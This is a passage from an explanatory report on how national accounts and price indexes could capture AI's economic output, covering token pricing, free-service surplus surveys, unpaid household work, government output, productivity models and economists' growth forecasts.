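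Buyers may also value the improvement less than the index implies. The index follows the cheapest model in each band, which is usually an open model that any company can download and run. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score. Yet in December 2025, open models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens used on OpenRouter. Either the scores leave out something buyers care about, or buyers have other reasons to avoid open models, such as privacy. Either way, many buyers weren't paying the prices in the index. OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, though, since programming makes up nearly half of its use.

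Buyers also often pass up the best models. Even at the 90th percentile, tokens came from a model that scored about 60 on the Intelligence Index, while the best model scored more than 70. The blog Conversable Economist makes the general point that extra speed and power may be worth less and less to users beyond some level. Demirer and colleagues warn that an increase from 20 to 21 points may not be worth the same as one from 60 to 61.

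Suppose the plumbing company that uses AI to write payment reminders spends the same amount as last year and sends the same number of reminders, but uses a better model. If the price of AI at constant quality has fallen by 94 percent, the index shows 16 times as much AI output. But the reminders may be only slightly better written, and the office manager may save no more time than before. Quality-adjusted AI output can therefore grow without an increase in the share of work automated.

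The index may be too low because it leaves out the first appearance of a model that can do something no earlier model could do at any price. A new band of higher scores enters the index only in the month after it appears, and the index includes only price changes after that. Hausman found the same kind of omission with mobile phones.

**The split between training and use** matters less. Korinek and McKelvey say they have only anecdotal evidence for dividing computing equally between the two. If running models took 30 percent of computing, total AI output would have grown by about 1,700 percent in 2025 instead of 2,271 percent, and AI GDP in current prices would have been $233 billion. If it took 70 percent, output would have grown by about 2,900 percent and AI GDP would have been $268 billion. A change in the split from one year to the next could have a larger effect, because it would change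 how fast spending on each activity grew.

**Profit margins** are a more serious problem, because the method combines the cost of computing with the price of tokens. If sellers cut prices by accepting lower margins, a dollar of computing doesn't produce any more. Suppose the price of an answer falls to a sixteenth while the seller's markup, the ratio of price to cost, falls by half. The cost has then fallen only to an eighth, and output per dollar of computing has grown 8-fold, not 16-fold. Korinek and McKelvey reply that AI companies seem to have positive but modest margins, which is consistent with stable margins, but they can't rule out shrinking ones. That risk has probably increased since. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that sellers were starting to price tokens more like a commodity.

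The spending estimate is also uncertain because Korinek and McKelvey kept the rental price of each type of chip the same in all three years. If rents fell, they overstated the growth in spending. Their estimate broadly agreed with chip sales after they allowed for the sales data covering the whole world. Their method also has an advantage over company revenue because it includes the computing behind free chatbots.

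### What it would add to economic growth

Most AI output is an intermediate input, like the $25 code generator in BEA's example from Section 1. Suppose the software firm still spends $25 on the generator and sells the same program for $100, but BEA decides that the generator is now 16 times as good. BEA would record more real output for the AI provider and less real value added for the software firm, which now seems to use far more inputs to make the same program, and GDP would stay the same. The better generator raises GDP only if it leads to more or better programs, or if the firm uses the time saved to make something else.

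Semiconductors are a useful precedent. Byrne and colleagues found a large error in the official price index for processors, but they concluded that correcting it would barely change real GDP growth, because most chips are inputs to other products. But AI that consumers buy directly counts as final spending, so correcting its price would have some effect on growth.

Korinek and McKelvey calculated an upper bound by assuming all of the quality improvement passes into final output. Under that assumption, official statistics would have understated growth by 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. BEA reported real growth of 2.8 percent in 2024, and BEA (2026) reported 2.1 percent in 2025. The corrected rates would be at most about 4.8 and 6.1 percent, which are unusually high for the United States but well below the 10 and 30 percent thresholds in growth-based definitions.

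Even this bound depends on how the index weights AI. At the end of 2024, AI GDP for the year was about 0.34 percent of GDP. With that weight, 27-fold growth in AI output would add about 9 percentage points to growth in 2025. In 2025 prices, however, AI output rose from $9 billion to $251 billion, which would add less than 1 point. A Fisher index averages the two and gives roughly 5 points, close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. The two weights give such different results because prices changed so much within a year.

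Korinek and McKelvey are concerned about the accuracy of official figures in the future. They don't claim that today's figures are badly wrong, and they accept earlier research that found errors in measuring digital technology too small to explain slow productivity growth (see Section 6 for this debate). Better chips and free websites still needed people to use them, which limited how much they could add to the economy. If AI replaces workers instead, this limit could disappear. They also expect that buyers may eventually compare the price of AI with wages instead of with the price of last year's AI. AI prices might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI output would show up more directly in GDP.

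A price index based on finished jobs would capture this change better than one based on tokens. Researchers could take a fixed set of jobs, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and record each year the lowest price for getting each one done to an acceptable standard, including the cost of checking. Until AI can do a job, that price is what a person charges. If a freelancer charges $200 for a project and AI can later do it for $50, the index would show a 75 percent fall in that project's price. If a later model did it for $5, the index would show a further fall of 90 percent. A model that scored higher on tests but still couldn't produce acceptable work would leave the price at $200.

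## Counting free services, unpaid work and government output

Much of what AI produces has no price, so a price index can't include it. Most people use chatbots for free. Some use them for unpaid work at home, such as filling in a tax return, and government offices use AI to provide services they don't sell. National accounts put no value on the free service, leave out the work at home, and often value the government service at what it costs to produce. AI can therefore do more work while recorded output stays the same or falls.

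### Putting a value on a free service

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's roughly 400 million weekly users paid for its standard subscription in May 2025. If an AI company rents $100 of computing to answer free users' questions and sells nothing, its value added is minus $100. If the data centre it rents from buys no inputs, the data centre's value added is $100, so the net effect on GDP is zero.

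Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to fill this gap. Statisticians could count the $100 cost as household consumption, or value free accounts at the price of paid ones. At $20 a month, ChatGPT's free accounts would have been worth about $92 billion a year worldwide, though their users had chosen not to pay that price. Researchers could also ask people what the service is worth to them.

GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), a proposed companion to GDP, takes the last approach. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) applied it to Facebook, using data from 2,885 American users in 2016 and 2017.

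1. **The offer.** Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for money. The researchers picked the amount at random from 12 values between $1 and $1,000.
2. **The check.** They carried out the choice of one person in every 200 and monitored whether those who took the money stayed off Facebook for 30 days. This gave people a reason to answer honestly.
3. **The curve.** They fitted a curve to the answers. If *p* is the payment, *m* the median value and *b* a number that sets how quickly people give in as the payment rises, the curve is:

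share who keep the service = 1 / (1 + (*p* / *m*)^*b*)

4. **The total.** The median came to $42.17 a month, with a 95 percent range of about $33 to $54. That is $506 a year, or $102 billion for 202 million American users.

A person's willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which they would give up a service. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that for a service with a price, this amount already equals consumer surplus, because people who give up a subscription also save the fee.

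To estimate Facebook's effect on growth, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added the $102 billion to American GDP in 2017 and nothing in 2003, before Facebook existed. This raised total growth over the 14 years from 28.82 to 29.50 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Their second method also needs the price at which nobody in 2003 would have wanted the 2017 version of Facebook, which they estimated at $2,152 a year. With this method, the contribution rose to 0.11 points a year. The price estimate came from a regression that left out the $1 and $1,000 offers. Including them raised the price to $8,126 and Facebook's estimated contribution to welfare over the period from $231 billion to $1,013 billion.

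They also valued smartphone cameras, which people pay for only as part of a phone. In a Dutch laboratory, 213 students stated the least they would accept to give up their phone camera for a month. The researchers ran a lottery in which one student in 50 could have the camera sealed with signed tape that broke if peeled off. The median was €68.13 a month, with an uncertainty range of about €34 to €137. Cameras in leading phones cost only $20 to $35 to make.

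The effect of cameras on growth is less clear. The abstract of the 2023 draft gives 0.63 percentage points a year, but the draft's detailed calculation gives 0.21. That calculation multiplies the monthly value by four to get a quarterly one. Multiplying by three would lower the result to about 0.16.

### What people would accept to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, similarly asked American users whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in exchange for an amount between $1 and $500. The last row below uses their median instead of their mean.

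| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Yearly total, using the mean | $116 billion | $172 billion |
| Yearly total, using the median | $4 billion | $16 billion |

The mean is almost 11 times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. If nine out of ten users would give it up for $10 a month and the tenth would want $500, the median is $10 and the mean is $59. Paying all ten to give it up would take $590 a month, which is ten times the mean, while ten times the median is only $100. The mean is therefore the right figure for calculating a total, if researchers can measure it.

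The mean is hard to estimate because it depends heavily on the few people with the highest valuations. The survey had seven possible offers and 1,908 respondents, so only about 270 people would have seen the $500 offer. About 12 percent of them, or roughly 33 people, turned it down, and nobody knows how much they would have wanted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above $500, which they call cautious.

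The published mean and median imply that *b* in the curve is about 0.41. With *b* below 1, the curve falls so slowly that the mean keeps growing without limit as the cap rises. Here is what the same curve gives with other caps:

| Highest value counted, per month | Mean, per month | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $39 | $53 billion |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172 billion |
| $1,000 | about $200 | about $280 billion |

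The $172 billion therefore depends partly on the researchers' choice of cap. The curve also implies that about 18 percent of users would refuse $500, but only 12 percent did, so it may overstate values at the top end even with the cap.

The choice between mean and median also affects comparisons. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the median for Facebook, to keep extreme answers from dominating, and the mean for AI. This makes AI appear worth more to Americans than Facebook, at $172 billion compared with $102 billion. Using medians for both, AI's total is $16 billion, less than a sixth of Facebook's. The researchers also compare the $172 billion with an estimated $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 and conclude that users get most of the benefit. With the median, the surplus and the revenue would be about equal.

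The answers may not be very reliable. Nobody in the AI survey had to give anything up, unlike in the Facebook experiment. In the 2025 conference talk *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson reported a very preliminary median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. But a small survey in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents for all AI tools together. Losing every AI tool should be at least as bad as losing one, so differences in samples or wording probably had a large effect.

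Changes over time are somewhat more reliable, provided the same bias affects every wave. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since estimated the total at $183 billion for July 2026. Value per user fell slightly after March, and all of the increase in the total since then came from new users.

### Why the surplus is neither GDP nor work

Adding another half a percent to American GDP for the surplus from free AI would exaggerate AI's share, because GDP leaves out the surplus from everything else too. That includes electricity and running water at home, which were among the things people valued most in Brynjolfsson's surveys.

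Adding up the surplus from every product would create a different problem, because the value of one product depends on what else is available. A person might want little money to give up either a chatbot or a search engine while keeping the other, but a great deal to give up both. Brynjolfsson allowed for substitutes within a category, such as two map services, but not between categories.

The same benefit could also be counted twice. Nearly half the respondents in the 2026 survey used AI for work. If AI helps a worker earn a bonus, the firm's sales already include the work that earned it, and the worker may count the bonus again when deciding how much to ask for.

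Some economists doubt that free services are free. Paul Schreyer of the OECD argues in *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019) that users barter for them by accepting advertisements or letting the company use their data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that GDP doesn't record the barter either, and that people take the advertisements and data use into account when they name a price. Schreyer has also suggested that the missing production takes place in households, which use the free service, their own time and their own equipment to produce their own leisure.

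That suggestion helps explain why surplus is a poor guide to the share of work automated. About 22 percent of the AI users surveyed in 2026 used AI for self-expression. Someone who enjoys talking to a chatbot every evening might want $500 to give it up, although it replaces no work. A bookkeeper who gives half the job to AI might give it up for $5, because the employer gets most of the benefit.

Respondents to the same survey said that AI supported, on average, about 20 percent of their work. But the survey counted a task as supported if doing it directly involved AI at all, so a report that someone wrote alone and then had a chatbot proofread would count in full.

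### Unpaid work at home

The production boundary excludes most services that households produce for themselves. Statisticians count a household activity as work if someone could hire another person to do it, so cooking dinner counts but watching a film doesn't. This test suits questions about automation because a task that a person could delegate to someone else could often be delegated to a machine too.

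Statisticians usually value unpaid work by taking the hours from time diaries, in which people record how they spend a day, and multiplying them by a wage. That wage can be the replacement cost, which is what it would cost to hire someone, or the opportunity cost, which is what the person could have earned instead. If a surgeon who earns $150 an hour spends four hours on a tax return that a $40-an-hour preparer could have done just as fast, the work is worth $160 at replacement cost and $600 at opportunity cost. Replacement cost is the better choice for measuring output, because the return is no more useful when a surgeon prepares it.

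In the United States, BEA publishes these estimates in its household production statistics. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, describes a new version that treats each household as a firm selling services to itself:

value of output = services of durable goods + labour + materials

The inputs to a home-cooked meal are the use of the stove, the cook's time and the ingredients. Value added excludes the ingredients, just as a firm's value added excludes its materials. On that basis, household production was worth about $5.6 trillion in 2024, or 16 percent of GDP extended to include it. It made up 30 percent of household consumption, extended in the same way.

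Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gets a much larger figure. It values unpaid household services at £1.7 trillion in 2023, or 61 percent of GDP. As a share of GDP and household services combined, that is about 38 percent, still more than twice the American share. The difference probably comes largely from method, since British households surely don't do twice as much unpaid work. ONS often multiplies the number of services by a market price instead of multiplying hours by a wage. For laundry, it multiplies the number of washes by the price of a wash. For childcare, it multiplies the hours children spend outside schools and nurseries by what a childminder charges, which gives a large total. *Household satellite account, UK* is due to be updated in November or December 2026 with estimates for 2024 and provisional ones for 2025.

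The choice of method matters even more once AI does some of the work. Suppose someone used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that took four hours. Now the same person does it in two hours with a free chatbot. Hiring help would cost $30 an hour, and the person values the time at the same rate. If nothing else changes, the measures move as follows:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| GDP | −$300 |
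| GDP plus household work, valued by hours | −$240 |
| GDP plus household work, valued at the market price of a return | $0 |
| The person's gain, after allowing for two hours of work | +$240 |
| Human time per return | −50% |

Only the last row measures automation. An account based on hours recovers only $60 of the $300 fall in GDP. If a better chatbot cut the time to six minutes, that $60 would fall to $3. Coyle and Poquiz point out that household accounts assume people produce most of the output, which will become less true as AI and robots do more at home. Bridgman's account leaves out personal computers because people also use them for leisure, so it wouldn't include the laptop running the chatbot.

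The fall in GDP may not last, because the person will probably spend some of the $300 they saved on something else, and the accountant may find other work. But even if GDP recovers, it still won't include the tax return. Brynjolfsson calls products like this "transition goods" and gives Wikipedia's replacement of printed encyclopedias as an example.

Household accounts could help detect such a shift, but so far they show little sign of one. The household share of extended American GDP fell from 18 percent in 2003 to 16 percent in 2024, and even the pandemic changed it only modestly. If people start using free AI in place of accountants and advisers, the increase should appear under household management, which covers administration. That category grew from 16 percent of household value added in 2003 to 18 percent in 2024, which is too small a rise over 21 years to attribute to AI.

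Some of the rules for counting unpaid work will also need updating. ONS counts driving oneself as unpaid work, even in a self-driving car, because someone has to supervise. Once cars need no supervision, ONS will have to decide whether the household is still producing a journey or only consuming one.

Including unpaid work would also make an economic-value definition much harder to meet. American wages total a little over $10 trillion a year, and household production is worth more than half that amount. If AI did half of all paid work and no household work, it would do only about a third of the total. To reach half while still doing no household work, it would have to do nearly 80 percent of paid work. The Charter's phrase "economically valuable work" could include unpaid work, so a definition meant to cover only paid work needs to include that limit explicitly.

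### Government offices and in-house software

Nobody buys a decision on a benefit claim, so it has no market price. Statisticians have often valued such services at what they cost to provide, mainly staff pay. Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year with clerks who cost $8 million. It replaces them with an AI system that costs $0.5 million and handles the same claims equally well.

| | With clerks | With AI | Change |
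|---|---|---|---|
| Claims handled | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0% |
| Output valued at cost | $8 million | $0.5 million | −94% |
| Output valued at the old cost of $80 a claim | $8 million | $8 million | 0% |

The office's output, valued at cost, falls by 94 percent. If the office had kept the clerks and also bought the AI system, output would have risen by 6 percent without anyone receiving a better service. The method also cannot show productivity gains, because it defines output as the office's spending on inputs.

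The usual remedy is to measure output directly, as in the last row of the table. Statisticians count the claims, pupils or operations and weight each kind by its cost in a base year. Britain already measures much of its public health care and education this way. The same counts would help measure automation, because dividing staff hours by the number of claims gives the human time each claim still takes.

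A direct measure corrects the quantity of the office's output but not its value in current prices, which is $0.5 million either way. The price of a claim has fallen from $80 to $5, so if statisticians later update the weights, the office's weight will fall to a sixteenth of what it was. The government's share of the economy in current prices could therefore shrink because AI had made its services cheaper.

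Counting cases also misses most changes in quality. If the clerks decided 90 percent of claims correctly and the AI decides 95 percent correctly, an index of correct decisions would rise by 5.6 percent while the number of claims stayed the same. The AI could also decide claims quickly but badly, so that the count rose while quality fell. Coyle and Poquiz argue that the benefits of AI in public services will come more from better results than from more services, so statisticians should measure results. Their example is a chatbot that accurately tells patients whether they need a doctor. If it works, patients will make fewer appointments, and an index of appointments will fall.

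Measuring results can also be difficult. Patients may recover because of better drugs or a mild winter, and it could take years to learn whether a school taught its pupils well. For a claims office, though, checking a random sample of decisions every year would probably be enough.

Similar problems affect software that companies write for themselves, which national accounts treat as investment. Because this software isn't sold, it has no market price, and statisticians generally value it by adding up the costs. Suppose a bank used to spend $1 million on programmers' time to build a new payments system and, with AI, can now build an equally good one for $200,000. Recorded investment falls by 80 percent. If the bank instead keeps all its programmers and they write five times as much software, recorded investment stays roughly the same. Anthropic's engineers, whose code changes increased fivefold,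 are closer to the second case.

The price index could correct this if it showed that a given piece of software had become 80 percent cheaper to make, but an index based on programmers' salaries would not. Coyle and Poquiz see the same difficulty with AI-made advertisements, films and songs, which can cost almost nothing to produce. Market prices help little here because nobody has agreed on a unit for a song or on how to compare an AI-made song with one by Taylor Swift.

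### What the 2025 accounting rules change

The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook for calculating GDP. Its 2025 edition classifies AI as a separate type of software, which should eventually allow countries to report investment in AI on its own. It also treats data as an asset, so building a collection of customer records or training data will count as investment, much as building a warehouse does.

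The rules recommend valuing data at the sum of its costs, including labour, bought inputs and the use of equipment, plus an expected profit for companies that sell on the market. This extends the method that works badly for the claims office. If AI collects and cleans the data for a tenth of the old cost, the recorded value of the same data could fall by about 90 percent. Market values would also be hard to use, because the value of training data depends on how good the resulting AI turns out to be.

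A handbook to the new edition lists seven kinds of unpaid household service, including childcare, cooking and shopping, and suggests tables that show them alongside the matching industries. BEA's new statistics follow this list. The tables supplement GDP without changing it, so a tax return done with a free chatbot is still not counted in the main accounts.

The new treatment of data does affect GDP itself, because spending that used to count as a business cost now counts as investment. If a country's data investment were worth 1 percent of GDP, adopting the rule would raise its measured GDP by about 1 percent without any change in the economy. Tests of a growth threshold should therefore compare only figures calculated under the same edition of the accounting rules.

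Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, want statistical agencies to start building satellite accounts for AI now. Their proposed account would show the AI sector's own production but not the claims office's lost clerks or the accountant's lost customer, so it would need to be used with direct output measures and household accounts.

### How much official figures could be missing

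Economists had a similar debate about the internet. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, but by only about 1.3 percent a year over the next decade. People got smartphones, free maps and social media during that slower decade, and some economists suspected that productivity was still growing fast but the statistics did not record it.

Two well-known papers found that measurement errors were too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), pointed out that official computer prices had been wrong before 2004 too. The United States made more of its own computer equipment then, so correcting the errors raised measured growth more for that period and made the slowdown slightly larger. They accepted that free services brought large benefits,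 but thought most of these came from better use of people's free time rather than faster growth in what businesses produce.

Chad Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, estimated that the economy would have produced about $3 trillion more a year by 2015 if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. Existing estimates of the surplus from the internet were far smaller. The slowdown also happened in dozens of countries, and it was no worse in those that used or produced more digital technology.

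The Facebook estimate supports their conclusion, since 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year would fill at most about 7 percent of the 1.5-point gap. But Facebook is only one product, and Brynjolfsson's later surveys put the surplus from 24 categories of digital goods at $900 a month. For roughly 260 million American adults, that would be about $2.8 trillion a year, close to the amount Syverson said was missing. This comparison is weak because the survey results are very preliminary, people might substitute one category for another, and some of the surplus existed before 2004. The surplus also wouldn't explain why countries with less digital technology slowed down just as much.

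The uncounted value of free AI is still far too small to hide very fast growth. Its estimated surplus rose by $67 billion between July 2025 and July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. For American growth in 2025 to have been 10 percent instead of 2.1 percent, about $2.5 trillion of output would have to be missing from that year's statistics.

AI may differ from the internet's free services because, as Korinek and McKelvey argue, it can replace labour. Those services mostly replaced a few paid products, such as encyclopedias, maps and camera film, or filled leisure time, so they could remove only a limited amount of activity from measured GDP. AI could in principle replace any paid service that a person can deliver through a computer.

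Suppose that over five years, free AI replaces services that used to make up 5 percent of GDP. If the displaced workers all find equally productive jobs, GDP returns to its old level, but output at the old prices is 5 percent higher than that because the country also has the free services. If none of them find work, GDP is 5 percent lower, although the country has the same services as before. In both cases, official figures understate growth by about 1 percentage point a year.

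The error depends on how much paid work moves to AI that is free or nearly free. If AI companies charge close to what people used to charge, GDP will record most of the output. For official growth to be 2 percent when true growth is 10 percent, free AI would have to take over services worth about 8 percent of GDP every year. A change that large would be hard to miss in the employment figures, unless the displaced workers found new jobs just as quickly.

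## Reading growth, productivity and employment for signs of automation

Automation can affect other statistics besides employment. Suppose an accountancy firm with 100 staff starts using AI and can now prepare the same tax returns with 60. If it lays off the other 40, employment falls. If it keeps all 100 and finds customers for two thirds more returns, output rises and employment stays the same. If it cuts its fees, customers spend the difference elsewhere and some of the growth appears in other industries. If it lays off staff without cutting fees, profits rise and labour's share of income falls.

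Growth, productivity and employment statistics don't show whether AI caused a change in them. To judge that, an analyst first needs to know how large a change a given amount of automation should produce.

### From one task to the whole economy

Economists usually start with Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For small improvements in a competitive economy, it gives this approximation:

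gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of total costs affected × fraction of those costs saved

If tax preparation makes up 1 percent of costs in the economy and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.3 percent.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to language models over ten years:

1. About 20 percent of American work, by value, consists of tasks that these models could affect.
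2. Companies would find it worth using AI for about 23 percent of that work, or 4.6 percent of the total.
3. Experiments suggest that AI saves about 27 percent of labour costs on such tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of their total cost, so the overall saving is about 15 percent.
4. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

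Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga don't think the 23 percent figure, the computer-vision estimate, applies to digital work (Section 2). Without it, the same calculation gives about 3 percent over the decade.

Other researchers use the same theorem but assume larger savings. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a person with and without AI. The average estimated saving was 80 percent. If everyone in the United States adopted current models over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year and total factor productivity growth by 1.1 points. The conversations don't show how long people spent checking or fixing the results. Randomised trials have usually found much smaller savings, such as 56, 26 and 14 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in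 half* reports that Anthropic roughly halved its productivity forecast after counting the tasks that Claude failed.

*AI Economics* (2026) attributes the whole gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates to the assumed saving per task. That seems too strong, because the share of work affected appears to differ too. Anthropic's estimate of 18 percent over ten years is about what a fivefold speed-up on 11 percent of paid work would produce, and 11 percent is more than twice Acemoglu's 4.6 percent.

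Acemoglu also treats AI's abilities as fixed. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, tried to measure how quickly the savings grow. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either without AI or with one of 13 models. Each year of model progress reduced the time people took by another 8 percent. Putting this trend into Acemoglu's framework gives a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade, or 1.8 percent a year. Newer models did better work alone, but the work people did with them was no better than with older models, which suggests that users settled for a certain standard.

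The forum post *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out its most important channels. Faster science is the obvious candidate for an omitted channel, because a cost-saving formula can include cheaper laboratory reports but not the value of a discovery nobody would otherwise have made.

These differences matter for the definition in Section 1 that requires total factor productivity to grow at three to five times its historical rate. BEA (2026) puts average growth from 1997 to 2024 at 0.65 percent a year, so the threshold would be about 2 to 3.3 percent. Adding Anthropic's original 1.1 points gives 1.75 percent, just below the lower end of that range. Adding Merali's 1.8 points gives about 2.5 percent, which would pass the lower end if the whole gain counts as total factor productivity. Adding Acemoglu's estimate would barely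 change growth.

### Why automating half of all work may only double output

Hulten's theorem is less reliable when the savings are large, because each task's share of costs changes as its price falls. The result then depends on bottleneck tasks, which limit total output however cheap other tasks become.

Suppose AI does half of all work at no cost, but the economy still needs the other half in a fixed proportion. The people who did the automated half move to the remaining half, which now has twice as many workers, so output doubles. More generally, if *a* is the share of work automated:

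new output ÷ old output = 1 / (1 − *a*)

The effect on yearly growth depends on how long the change takes:

| Share of work automated | Output multiplied by | Extra growth a year, over 20 years | Over 10 years | Over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.1% | 2.3% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5% | 7.2% | 26% |
| 80% | 5 | 8.4% | 17% | 71% |
| 90% | 10 | 12% | 26% | 115% |
| 99% | 100 | 26% | 58% | 364% |

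The same technology could be transformative under one definition and not under another. AI that automated half of all work in 20 years would meet many share-of-work definitions, but annual growth would stay well below the 10 percent threshold. If the automation took only three years, growth would be about 28 or 29 percent a year, including ordinary growth of 2 percent, which is still slightly below the 30 percent threshold.

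The table also assumes that displaced workers find jobs in the remaining half. If none of them do, the economy still produces only as much as the remaining half allows:

| | Displaced workers move to other work | Displaced workers stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Output | +100% | 0% |
| Hours worked | 0% | −50% |
| Output per hour | +100% | +100% |

In this example, output per hour is a better sign of automation than GDP or employment, because it doubles either way. But it can also rise when firms buy more equipment or when a recession closes the least productive businesses.

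Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the remaining tasks weak links. He argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of them. The first table shows that going from 80 to 90 percent automation adds more output than all the automation before it.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines keep improving after they take over a task. They estimate that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 20 years, that difference makes a machine's output about 1.8 times what it would have been at the human pace. A calculation that counts only the initial saving from automating a task leaves out this later gain. Markus' Academy (2026), summarizing their work, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation.

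Their forecasts still vary enormously with their assumptions. In the results that Coey (2026) cites in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, which would meet a 10 percent threshold but not a 30 percent one. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by then because they think automation will happen sooner than Jones assumes.

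*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI automates tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast AI will automate tasks and how much work will prove impossible or very slow to automate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points to land and natural resources, which AI can't create, and to organisations and politics, which may adapt slowly.

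### Labour's share of income

If AI does more of the work, people should eventually earn a smaller share of national income. In Restrepo's model, described in Section 2, once AGI has automated every bottleneck task, output grows as fast as computing power, which increases without limit. People can still earn something by working, because their work frees computers for other uses. But their total earnings stop growing while output continues to grow, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

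Restrepo gives an upper limit for labour's share in such an economy:

human computing power / (human + machine computing power)

Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 10^26 to 10^28 for 8 billion people. Restrepo puts all existing computers at about 10^21. Machine computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million before this limit on labour's share fell to one half. If it tripled every year, that would take about 10 to 14 years. Growth may not be that fast, and the brain estimates are very rough, but the limit shows that AGI could exist for years before labour's share had to collapse.

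Labour's share may not fall steadily on the way there. In the fixed-proportion example, AI does half the work at no cost, so all the money goes to the people and machines that do the other half. If people do that half without machines, labour's share is 100 percent. According to Markus' Academy, Jones and Tonetti similarly conclude that capital's share falls when automation is incomplete, and that labour's share falls to zero only when automation is complete. The same effect made task A's share of spending shrink in Section 2. A stable labour share is therefore weak evidence that little automation has happened.

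A falling labour share is also hard to interpret. According to a write-up of a talk by Jones on the blog survival8 (2026), labour received about two thirds of American income for most of the past 75 years, but this share has fallen by roughly 10 percent in the last 25. If that means a tenth of the original share, labour now receives about 60 percent. Economists still disagree about whether automation or the market power of large companies caused the fall. Most of the fall happened before language models were useful, so it can't show that they have replaced many workers.

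### What economists expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters separately about AI's abilities and its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasting and 401 members of the public took part, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

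They gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at many cognitive and physical tasks. It surpasses all freelance software engineers and paralegals, does years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today, but nobody has to be using it yet. Such AI would probably meet Karnofsky's task-based condition.

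These are the economists' median forecasts:

| | All scenarios considered | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58% | 55% |

Participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6 percent in 2025. The economists attribute only about half of the fall to 55 percent, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. They attribute the rest to ageing and other causes, so participation of 55 percent wouldn't by itself show that AI had displaced people on that scale.

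The economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. Their 80 percent ranges for its effects were wide, at 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. The top of the growth range is below the 10 percent threshold.

They disagree about the long run mostly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it will arrive. A hypothetical example shows how researchers can separate the two. Suppose an economist gives rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, and expects growth of 3.5 percent if it happens and 2.3 percent otherwise. The overall forecast is 2.5 percent. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50 percent increases the forecast to only 2.9 percent, but keeping the chance at 14 percent and expecting rapid progress to bring growth of 15 percent increases it to 4.1 percent.

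The economists who expected modest growth cited an ageing population, shortages of power and chips, work that still needs people, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. Those who expected the fastest growth usually pointed to scientific breakthroughs. Some economists doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That record is a reasonable starting point, but it is weak evidence about a scenario in which machines do most kinds of work better than people, because no country has experienced one.

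The survey ended before the models that did best on the tests in Section 3 were released. Newer results might change how likely the economists think rapid progress is, but they wouldn't directly settle the larger disagreement about the effects of such progress.

### What the current American figures show

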